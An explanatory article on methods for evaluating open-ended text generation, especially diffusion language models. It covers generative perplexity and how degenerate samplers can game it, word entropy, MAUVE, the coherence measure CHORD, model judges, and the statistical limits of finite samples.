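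In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) gave each fill five ratings, including one for whether it connected the text on both sides. They created 9,142 gaps by removing one to three sentences from stories, news and encyclopedia articles, and tested 20 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Two experienced annotators each rated 300 fills, spending about eight minutes on each. The annotators agreed fairly well on whether a fill connected the text before and after it (0.72 out of a possible 1), but less well on whether it was consistent with the story as a whole (0.49).

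GPT-4.1-mini rated the full set. Its scores had an average rank correlation of about 0.6 with those of individual annotators, so it is a usable but rough substitute for them. By its ratings, similarity to the original was a poor guide to quality. With moderately detailed instructions, Llama-3.3-70B tied for the highest average similarity score but got only 3.65 out of 5 for quality, below the average of 3.80. Gemma-2-2B scored lower on similarity but got the highest quality rating, 3.99.

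The human ratings cover only 300 fills from 20 models, or about 15 per model. That is too few to show whether a model with 2 billion parameters really wrote better fills than one with 70 billion, which would be surprising. The test also capped each output at twice the length of the missing passage, which limits how far a fill can overrun. Only 2,700 of the gaps were in the middle of a text, and most of the others were at the opening, where a fill has little or no prefix to follow.

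## Comparing a model's samples with human writing

Evaluators draw many samples from a model and compare the whole collection with human writing, because checking one text at a time would miss failures such as a model writing the same good story every time. They rely on this method most for diffusion language models, because nobody can compute a comparable held-out perplexity for them. A diffusion model can reach the same text through an enormous number of refinement sequences, and computing the text's probability would require summing over all of them.

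### Generative perplexity

The usual substitute is generative perplexity. A program draws samples from the model under test, called the generator, and a fixed left-to-right model, usually GPT-2 Large, scores them. Let G(x) be the generator's probability for text x and R(x) the scorer's. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, split the average score into two parts:

−Σ G(x) log R(x) = −Σ G(x) log G(x) + Σ G(x) log(G(x)/R(x)).

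The first part is the generator's entropy, which measures how varied its texts are. The second is its divergence from the scorer. Dividing the total by the number of tokens and taking the exponential gives the generative perplexity.

The loss on human text splits in the same way, but its entropy part is the same for every model. When a model's samples are scored, the entropy part depends on the model that generated them, so a model can improve its score by writing more like the scorer or by producing less varied texts.

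A generator with no variety gets the best possible score if it always produces the scorer's most probable text, x*. Every text has a negative log-probability of at least −log R(x*) under the scorer, so the average can't be lower than that, and a generator that always produces x* reaches this minimum. For example, suppose the scorer has perfectly learned the coin that lands heads 60% of the time and scores sequences of 100 flips.

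| Generator | Entropy | Divergence from scorer | Total | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same coin | 67.3 | 0 | 67.3 | 1.96 |
| Always 100 heads | 0 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 1.67 |

The perfect copy of the coin gets the worse score. A generator that used the coin half the time and produced 100 heads the other half would score 1.81, so the score improves as the generator produces that sequence more often.

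### Samplers that learned nothing

Franca and Tong tested whether meaningless text could get a good score in practice. They built four samplers that need no training, only counts of common tokens and phrases, and used each to generate 1,024 texts of 1,024 tokens. The table compares these texts with human web text and with text from Plaid, a diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters. A higher MAUVE score means a closer match to human text.

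| Source | Generative perplexity | Word entropy within a text | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| The 400 commonest tokens in order, repeated | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| 512 random common tokens, then the same 512 again | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Random common five-token phrases | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
| Random tokens from the 64 commonest | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |

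The trained diffusion models in the comparison scored between 19.3 and 110.5, so all four samplers fall within that range. The repeated list scored better than Plaid, although it starts with a comma, "the" and a full stop and never forms a sentence.

The list probably scores well because GPT-2 Large, like other language models, copies from its context. The sampler goes through the list about two and a half times in 1,024 tokens. GPT-2 Large predicts the first pass very poorly but later passes easily. If each of the first 400 tokens had a loss of 7.6 nats and the rest had zero loss, the perplexity would be 19.5, close to the actual score. The same assumption gives 6.4 for a list of 250 tokens. Shorter lists scored between 4.7 and 7.1, far better than human text, with word entropies in the same range as the trained models'.

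### Why word entropy misses identical samples

Researchers often report word entropy alongside generative perplexity to catch loops. For each text, a program counts how often each token occurs and computes

−Σ p(w) log p(w),

where p(w) is the share of the text made up of token w. A text that repeats one token scores 0, and a text that uses 400 tokens equally often scores ln 400, or 5.99. The repeated list therefore passes easily.

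The program computes this entropy for each text separately and then averages the results. It never compares one text with another, so a thousand copies of one newspaper article have the same average as the article itself. The list sampler produces the same text every time, so its true entropy is zero, but it has the highest word entropy in the comparison.

An evaluator can instead line up the samples and measure how much the token at each position varies between them. This position-wise entropy is zero for the list, but it ignores dependence between positions. Suppose a generator writes "yes yes" half the time and "no no" the other half. Each position has an entropy of ln 2, for a total of 2 ln 2, but the true entropy is ln 2 because the first word determines the second. The measure also overstates the entropy of the sampler that copies its first 512 tokens. When Franca and Tong divided generative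 perplexity by the exponential of the position-wise entropy, that sampler beat every trained diffusion model.

Subtracting the true entropy would avoid both problems, but nobody can estimate it from a realistic number of samples. If all 1,024 samples differ, the simplest estimate is ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, whether the model can write a few thousand texts or billions. By comparison, human texts of that length each have a negative log-likelihood of about 2,900 nats under GPT-2 Large.

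Trained models show milder versions of this failure. CoBit-M, another diffusion model, had the lowest generative perplexity of the trained models, at 19.3, and a normal word entropy of 5.39. But its samples overlapped heavily with each other, scoring 0.545 on Self-BLEU, compared with 0.050 for human texts. When Franca and Tong gave it more refinement steps, its perplexity fell, but its samples moved further from human text on another measure.

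Repetition within a text can have the same effect. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unifusion*, found that in diffusion models that fill masked positions, extra steps sometimes lowered both perplexity and word entropy while the output turned into repeated numbers and templates. One sample from a model with a perplexity of 60 consists largely of clock times, while a sample from their own model, whose perplexity was worse at 98, reads like a brochure for agricultural training. They chose these samples as illustrations, so the contrast may be sharper than usual.

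### Comparing whole curves

*Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) proposes a way to separate real improvement from lost variety. If a model's entropy falls by δ per token and its divergence from the scorer stays the same, its generative perplexity is multiplied by e^(−δ). A fall of 0.3 lowers perplexity by 26% without bringing the model closer to the scorer. A developer can often produce such a fall by lowering the temperature.

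They compared three small diffusion models, MDLM, Duo and CANDI, and found that modest changes in temperature reversed the rankings. They describe the accompanying entropy differences of about 0.3 as minor. But in one comparison with eight refinement steps, MDLM had an entropy of 5.89 and Duo 5.07. Most human texts fall between 5.2 and 5.7, so checking each model against that range would have ruled out the comparison.

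To remedy this, they generate text at many temperatures and plot each model's perplexity against its word entropy. An evaluator can then compare the curves at equal entropy. If, at an entropy of 5.4, one model has a perplexity of 60 and another has 80, the first has the lower divergence, provided word entropy is a fair guide to true entropy. At equal perplexity, the model with the higher entropy has the lower divergence.

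The models' curves can still cross, so their ranking can depend on where they are compared. Duo did best when the three models matched the average entropy of human text, and CANDI did best when they matched its perplexity. An evaluator then has to decide which comparison matters more.

The method makes three assumptions:

- The scorer is a good stand-in for human writing.
- Generative perplexity, measured on a sample, puts models in the right order by average cost under the scorer.
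- Word entropy puts models in the same order as the true entropy of their whole texts.

The repeated list is a counterexample to the last assumption. Pynadath and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that word entropy approximates the average entropy at each position, and that the sum over positions is an upper limit on the true entropy. But a model with a smaller upper limit can still have the higher true entropy. The approximation also fails for the list, because its entropy at each position is zero.

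This matters less when the curves come from similar models at different temperatures, since none of them is likely to output a fixed list. Still, CoBit-M's word entropy was in the middle half of the human range even though its samples had become so alike. The curves are therefore useful only after another test has shown that a model's samples differ from each other.

### How MAUVE works

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) compares the generated collection directly with a human one. The paper used 5,000 texts from each source. The calculation has four steps.

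1. GPT-2 Large processes each text, and the program keeps the hidden state at the last token, a list of numbers that partly represents the text.
2. A clustering method called k-means sorts all the texts, human and generated together, into groups with similar numbers. The usual number of groups is a tenth of the sample size, or 500 for 5,000 texts.
3. The program counts the share of human texts (P) and of generated texts (Q) in each group.
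4. It compares P and Q with mixtures of the two and combines the results into one score.

Mixtures are necessary because some groups may contain only human or only generated texts, which would make a direct divergence infinite. For each λ between 0 and 1, the program forms the mixture M = λP + (1 − λ)Q and plots the point

(exp(−c × KL(Q, M)), exp(−c × KL(P, M))),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and c is usually 5. The points form a curve, and the area under it is the MAUVE score. If P and Q are identical, every point is at (1, 1) and the score is 1.

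Suppose there are only two groups, with human texts split evenly between them and 90% of the generated texts in one. At λ = 0.5, the mixture has 70% in one group and 30% in the other, the divergences are 0.116 and 0.087, and the point on the curve is (0.56, 0.65). The area under the whole curve is about 0.67.

If no group contains both kinds of text, the points are ((1 − λ)⁵, λ⁵) and the area is 1/252, or 0.004. The repeated list's score of 0.004 is therefore the lowest possible, which means the clustering completely separated the list from human writing.

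According to *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022), MAUVE's success comes largely from replacing individual texts with groups. Two collections of stories will have almost no texts in common, but they can have similar proportions of their texts in each group. But grouping also prevents MAUVE from detecting differences between texts in the same group. The same analysis found that the groups were sensitive to damaged syntax and coherence but not to several surface changes.

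The features can also be a weakness, because the hidden state at the last token mostly reflects the end of the text. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) reports that random or shuffled tokens at the start or in the middle of texts lowered the score by only about 3%. With features from RoBERTa, a model that reads in both directions, errors at any position lowered the score severely. The standard version could therefore miss a continuation that starts badly but ends well.

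MAUVE also needs a large sample. Its developers recommend at least a few thousand texts per source, because smaller samples give scores that are too high and vary more between runs. Dividing the texts into more groups captures finer differences but leaves fewer texts in each group. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) derives a good balance by increasing the number of groups with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as many texts would justify twice as many groups. The rule of one group per ten texts is a practical choice that makes the number of groups grow much faster, in proportion to the sample size.

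### CHORD

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, designed CHORD to detect text that is fluent in each sentence but incoherent as a whole. CHORD also compares two collections of text, but uses different features and a different distance.

CHORD places each text in a prompt that asks what the passage means in one word, "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas". It runs the prompt through a language model, Qwen3.5-27B by default, without generating an answer. It then takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt, three layers from the top of the network. This hidden state is a vector of 5,120 numbers that contains information the model would need to answer.

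To compare two texts with hidden states a and b, CHORD uses the kernel

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical states and approaches 0 as they move apart. The scale σ is the median distance between human texts, so a typical human pair has a similarity of e^(−1/2), or 0.61. The distance between the collections is then

(average k within the generated texts) + (average k within the human texts) − 2 × (average k between the two).

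If the collections are alike, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. For example, averages of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.50 give a distance of 0.26. If the generator produced the same text every time, the first average would rise to 1 and the distance to 0.61, assuming the average between the collections stayed at 0.50. CHORD can therefore detect a lack of variety that scoring each text separately would miss.

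### Nine kinds of damage and a harmless control

A useful measure of coherence should change more when a text is damaged than when it is harmlessly reworded. To test this, Liu and colleagues took 500 human passages from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit and damaged copies of them in nine ways. A language model introduced contradictions, causal reversals, broken transitions and changes of topic by rewriting up to three sentences in each passage. For example, it changed "You may opt out at any time" to "You may opt in at any time". Simple programs made the other changes. As a control, the language model paraphrased up to three sentences in each passage.

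To put every measure on the same scale, the researchers then repeatedly compared two sets of undamaged human texts to find each measure's normal average and variation. They expressed each result as the number of standard deviations above that average. For MAUVE, they used a related divergence between the groups instead of the final score, because the score barely changes once two collections are far apart. The table gives results for the most severe version of each change. The judge is the same Qwen model, which rated each passage's writing from 0 to 10.

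| Change | CHORD | MAUVE, GPT-2 features | Generative perplexity | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 84.3 | 27.6 | 1.1 | 16.2 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 25.6 | 23.1 | 0.8 | 9.5 |
| Broken transition | 331 | 21.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 |
| Change of topic | 79.7 | 18.9 | 1.8 | 16.9 |
| Sentences reordered | 358 | 24.5 | 7.4 | 28.1 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 740 | 1.1 | 46.9 | 40.0 |
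| Sentences duplicated | 857 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 42.6 |
| Sentences from diffusion models | 1,150 | 35.8 | 62.4 | 49.0 |
| Sentences from other documents | 1,082 | 44.9 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| Harmless paraphrase | 6.0 | 27.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

MAUVE responded almost equally to contradictions (27.6) and harmless paraphrases (27.3), so it couldn't separate them. Rewriting more sentences didn't raise its response to contradictions. It may have detected the editing model's style instead of the contradictions. Its low response to shuffled words is surprising, given the earlier finding that its groups react to damaged syntax. The small sample may partly explain this.

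CHORD reliably responded more strongly to all nine kinds of damage than to the paraphrases. When the damage was milder, it missed some causal reversals. It also responded strongly when human sentences from other documents replaced just a tenth of a passage's sentences, which is the kind of fault a bad fill creates.

The choice of features explains most of the difference between CHORD and MAUVE. GPT-2 features with CHORD's distance detected only three kinds of damage, while CHORD's features with MAUVE's divergence detected all nine. The coherence prompt helped only when the model could follow it. With Qwen3.5-27B, 38 of 40 damaged sets were detected with the prompt and 29 without it. With GPT-2-XL and the prompt, 2 were detected, and in 27 paraphrase had a larger effect than damage.

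### Continuing a prefix

Liu and colleagues also tested CHORD on text continuation. They gave each model 128 tokens from a web page, had it write 128 more, and used the measures to compare 80 continuations per model with 80 human ones. Lower scores are better for CHORD and, by convention, for perplexity.

| Continuation | CHORD | MAUVE | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.1 | 0.92 | 27.7 |
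| GPT-2 Medium, top-p 0.95 | 58.3 | 0.80 | 16.6 |
| GPT-2 Medium, temperature 1.6 | 145.3 | 0.94 | 68.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium, greedy decoding | 216.9 | 0.11 | 2.9 |
| SEDD, a diffusion model | 244.1 | 0.88 | 113.0 |
| MDLM, a diffusion model | 291.1 | 0.87 | 155.3 |

Greedy decoding scored best on generative perplexity, well ahead of human writing, as expected of a measure that rewards predictable text. High-temperature text scored above human text on MAUVE, but only by 0.02, which may well be chance because there were 80 texts per source, far below the recommended few thousand. CHORD's ranking is the most plausible of the three.

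No human readers rated these continuations. The blind study that Liu and colleagues cite in support of CHORD's ranking used text written without a prefix. Two people compared 60 pairs of one human text and one model text, and could call a tie. Human text won 89% of the judgments against diffusion and related models, and 48% against GPT-2, which won 33%. These results support ranking GPT-2 above the diffusion models, but the 20 pairs for GPT-2 are too few to reliably separate its text from human text. The study included no greedy or high-temperature text, so it can't confirm CHORD's ranking of the decoding rules.

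Better support comes from 3,240 human judgments that MAUVE's developers had collected for eight combinations of GPT-2 size and decoding rule. CHORD's ranking of the combinations had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking for which text made sense, with only one pair of neighbours swapped. The correlation with the same human ranking was 0.88 for generative perplexity, −0.19 for MAUVE with GPT-2 features, and 0.93 for MAUVE with features from another model, ELECTRA.

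MAUVE's developers had reported that it agreed with human judgments better than earlier measures did. Liu and colleagues attribute its poor result to its sensitivity to text length. In another of their tests, GPT-2 Large's MAUVE score was 0.58 when they cut texts to 384 tokens and 0.83 when they cut them to 512, although they used only 500 texts per source.

CHORD's developers also designed the nine kinds of damage, the control and the prompt, so the measure's good results on that test are unsurprising. They chose the network layer by comparing layers on the same kinds of damage, although neighbouring layers gave similar results. Qwen models did both the editing and the scoring, so CHORD may have been detecting Qwen's style. When a Mistral model did the editing instead, CHORD detected 11 of 12 sets of edited passages, compared with 10 when Qwen did it.

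These results don't show whether CHORD would detect empty text, such as a coherent page of platitudes, because none of the nine changes makes a text empty. Liu and colleagues also caution that CHORD doesn't measure factual accuracy or usefulness, and that its scores are comparable only when the human texts, the prompt and the scoring model are the same.

### Do model judges make this unnecessary?

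The judge in the damage test also detected all nine changes. CHORD responded more strongly to them, but it also responded more strongly to the control, a harmless paraphrase. The judge's response was 16.2 for contradictions and 0.3 for the paraphrase, while CHORD's was 84.3 and 6.0, so the judge separated the two more clearly in proportion. The test therefore doesn't show that CHORD is better than asking the same model for a rating.

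Judges also did well on the untrained samplers. Franca and Tong had four language models compare pairs of texts, and three ranked every sampler below every trained model. The fourth often called both texts poor and declared a tie.

But a judge that rates texts separately can't detect that they are all the same. A collection's average rating can't exceed that of its best text, so a model gets the highest average by producing that text every time. The same argument applies to generative perplexity and to judges that compare each text with an opponent's. Nemotron, one of the better judges, ranked CoBit-M third among the twelve trained models, although CoBit-M's repetitive collection came last on average across six comparisons with human text.

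Human readers have the same limitation, and short excerpts make it worse. In Franca and Tong's human study, nine people compared 35-word openings and rated those from two diffusion models higher than those from real web text. A text has little room to loop or lose its subject in so short a passage.

Franca and Tong recommend combining a judge with entropy measures and several comparisons of collections, each using different features. The choice of features matters because changing them moved one model from second place to ninth, while changing only the distance measure barely affected the ranking.

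### What no finite sample can show

Even a perfect detector will miss a rare failure if none of the samples contain it. If a model loops in 1% of its samples, the chance of seeing no loops in 300 independent samples is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Finding no loops in 300 samples is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

More generally, if the failure rate is r, the chance of no failures in n samples is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when r is roughly 3/n, so that is the highest failure rate that is still reasonably plausible after n samples with no failures. The last column applies that rate to a service that handles a million requests a day.

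| Samples with no failures | Highest plausible rate | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% | 37,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 2,900 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |

Comparing two models takes even more samples. An evaluator needs about 2,300 samples from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between loop rates of 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level.

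Distances between collections are less sensitive to rare failures than simple counts are. Suppose a share ε of a model's texts are failures and the rest match human writing perfectly. CHORD's distance is then ε² times the distance for a collection of failures alone. In the tests without a prefix, MDLM's texts had a distance of 0.58 from human writing. If 1% of a model's texts were that bad and the rest were perfect, the distance would rise by 0.00006. The distance between two sets of 500 human texts averaged 0.0017 and varied by about 0.0004 from pair to pair. The rise would be too small to detect against that variation, although a reader who checked 500 of the model's texts would expect to find five failures.

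A set of samples also can't show how many different texts a model can write. If a generator chose at random from a million stored texts, 1,024 samples would contain no duplicates 59% of the time. If the stored texts were written by humans, the samples could also get excellent MAUVE and CHORD scores. Measuring perplexity on new human text would expose such a model, as Theis and colleagues' example of memorised training data shows, but that test is very hard to run on diffusion models.

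All these calculations assume that the samples were generated under the same conditions as real use. A clean result on 300 news openings doesn't give a failure rate for tables, a different temperature or much longer output. Chen and Wang, for example, found loops in 21% of Qwen3-4B's structured outputs but none in its prose.
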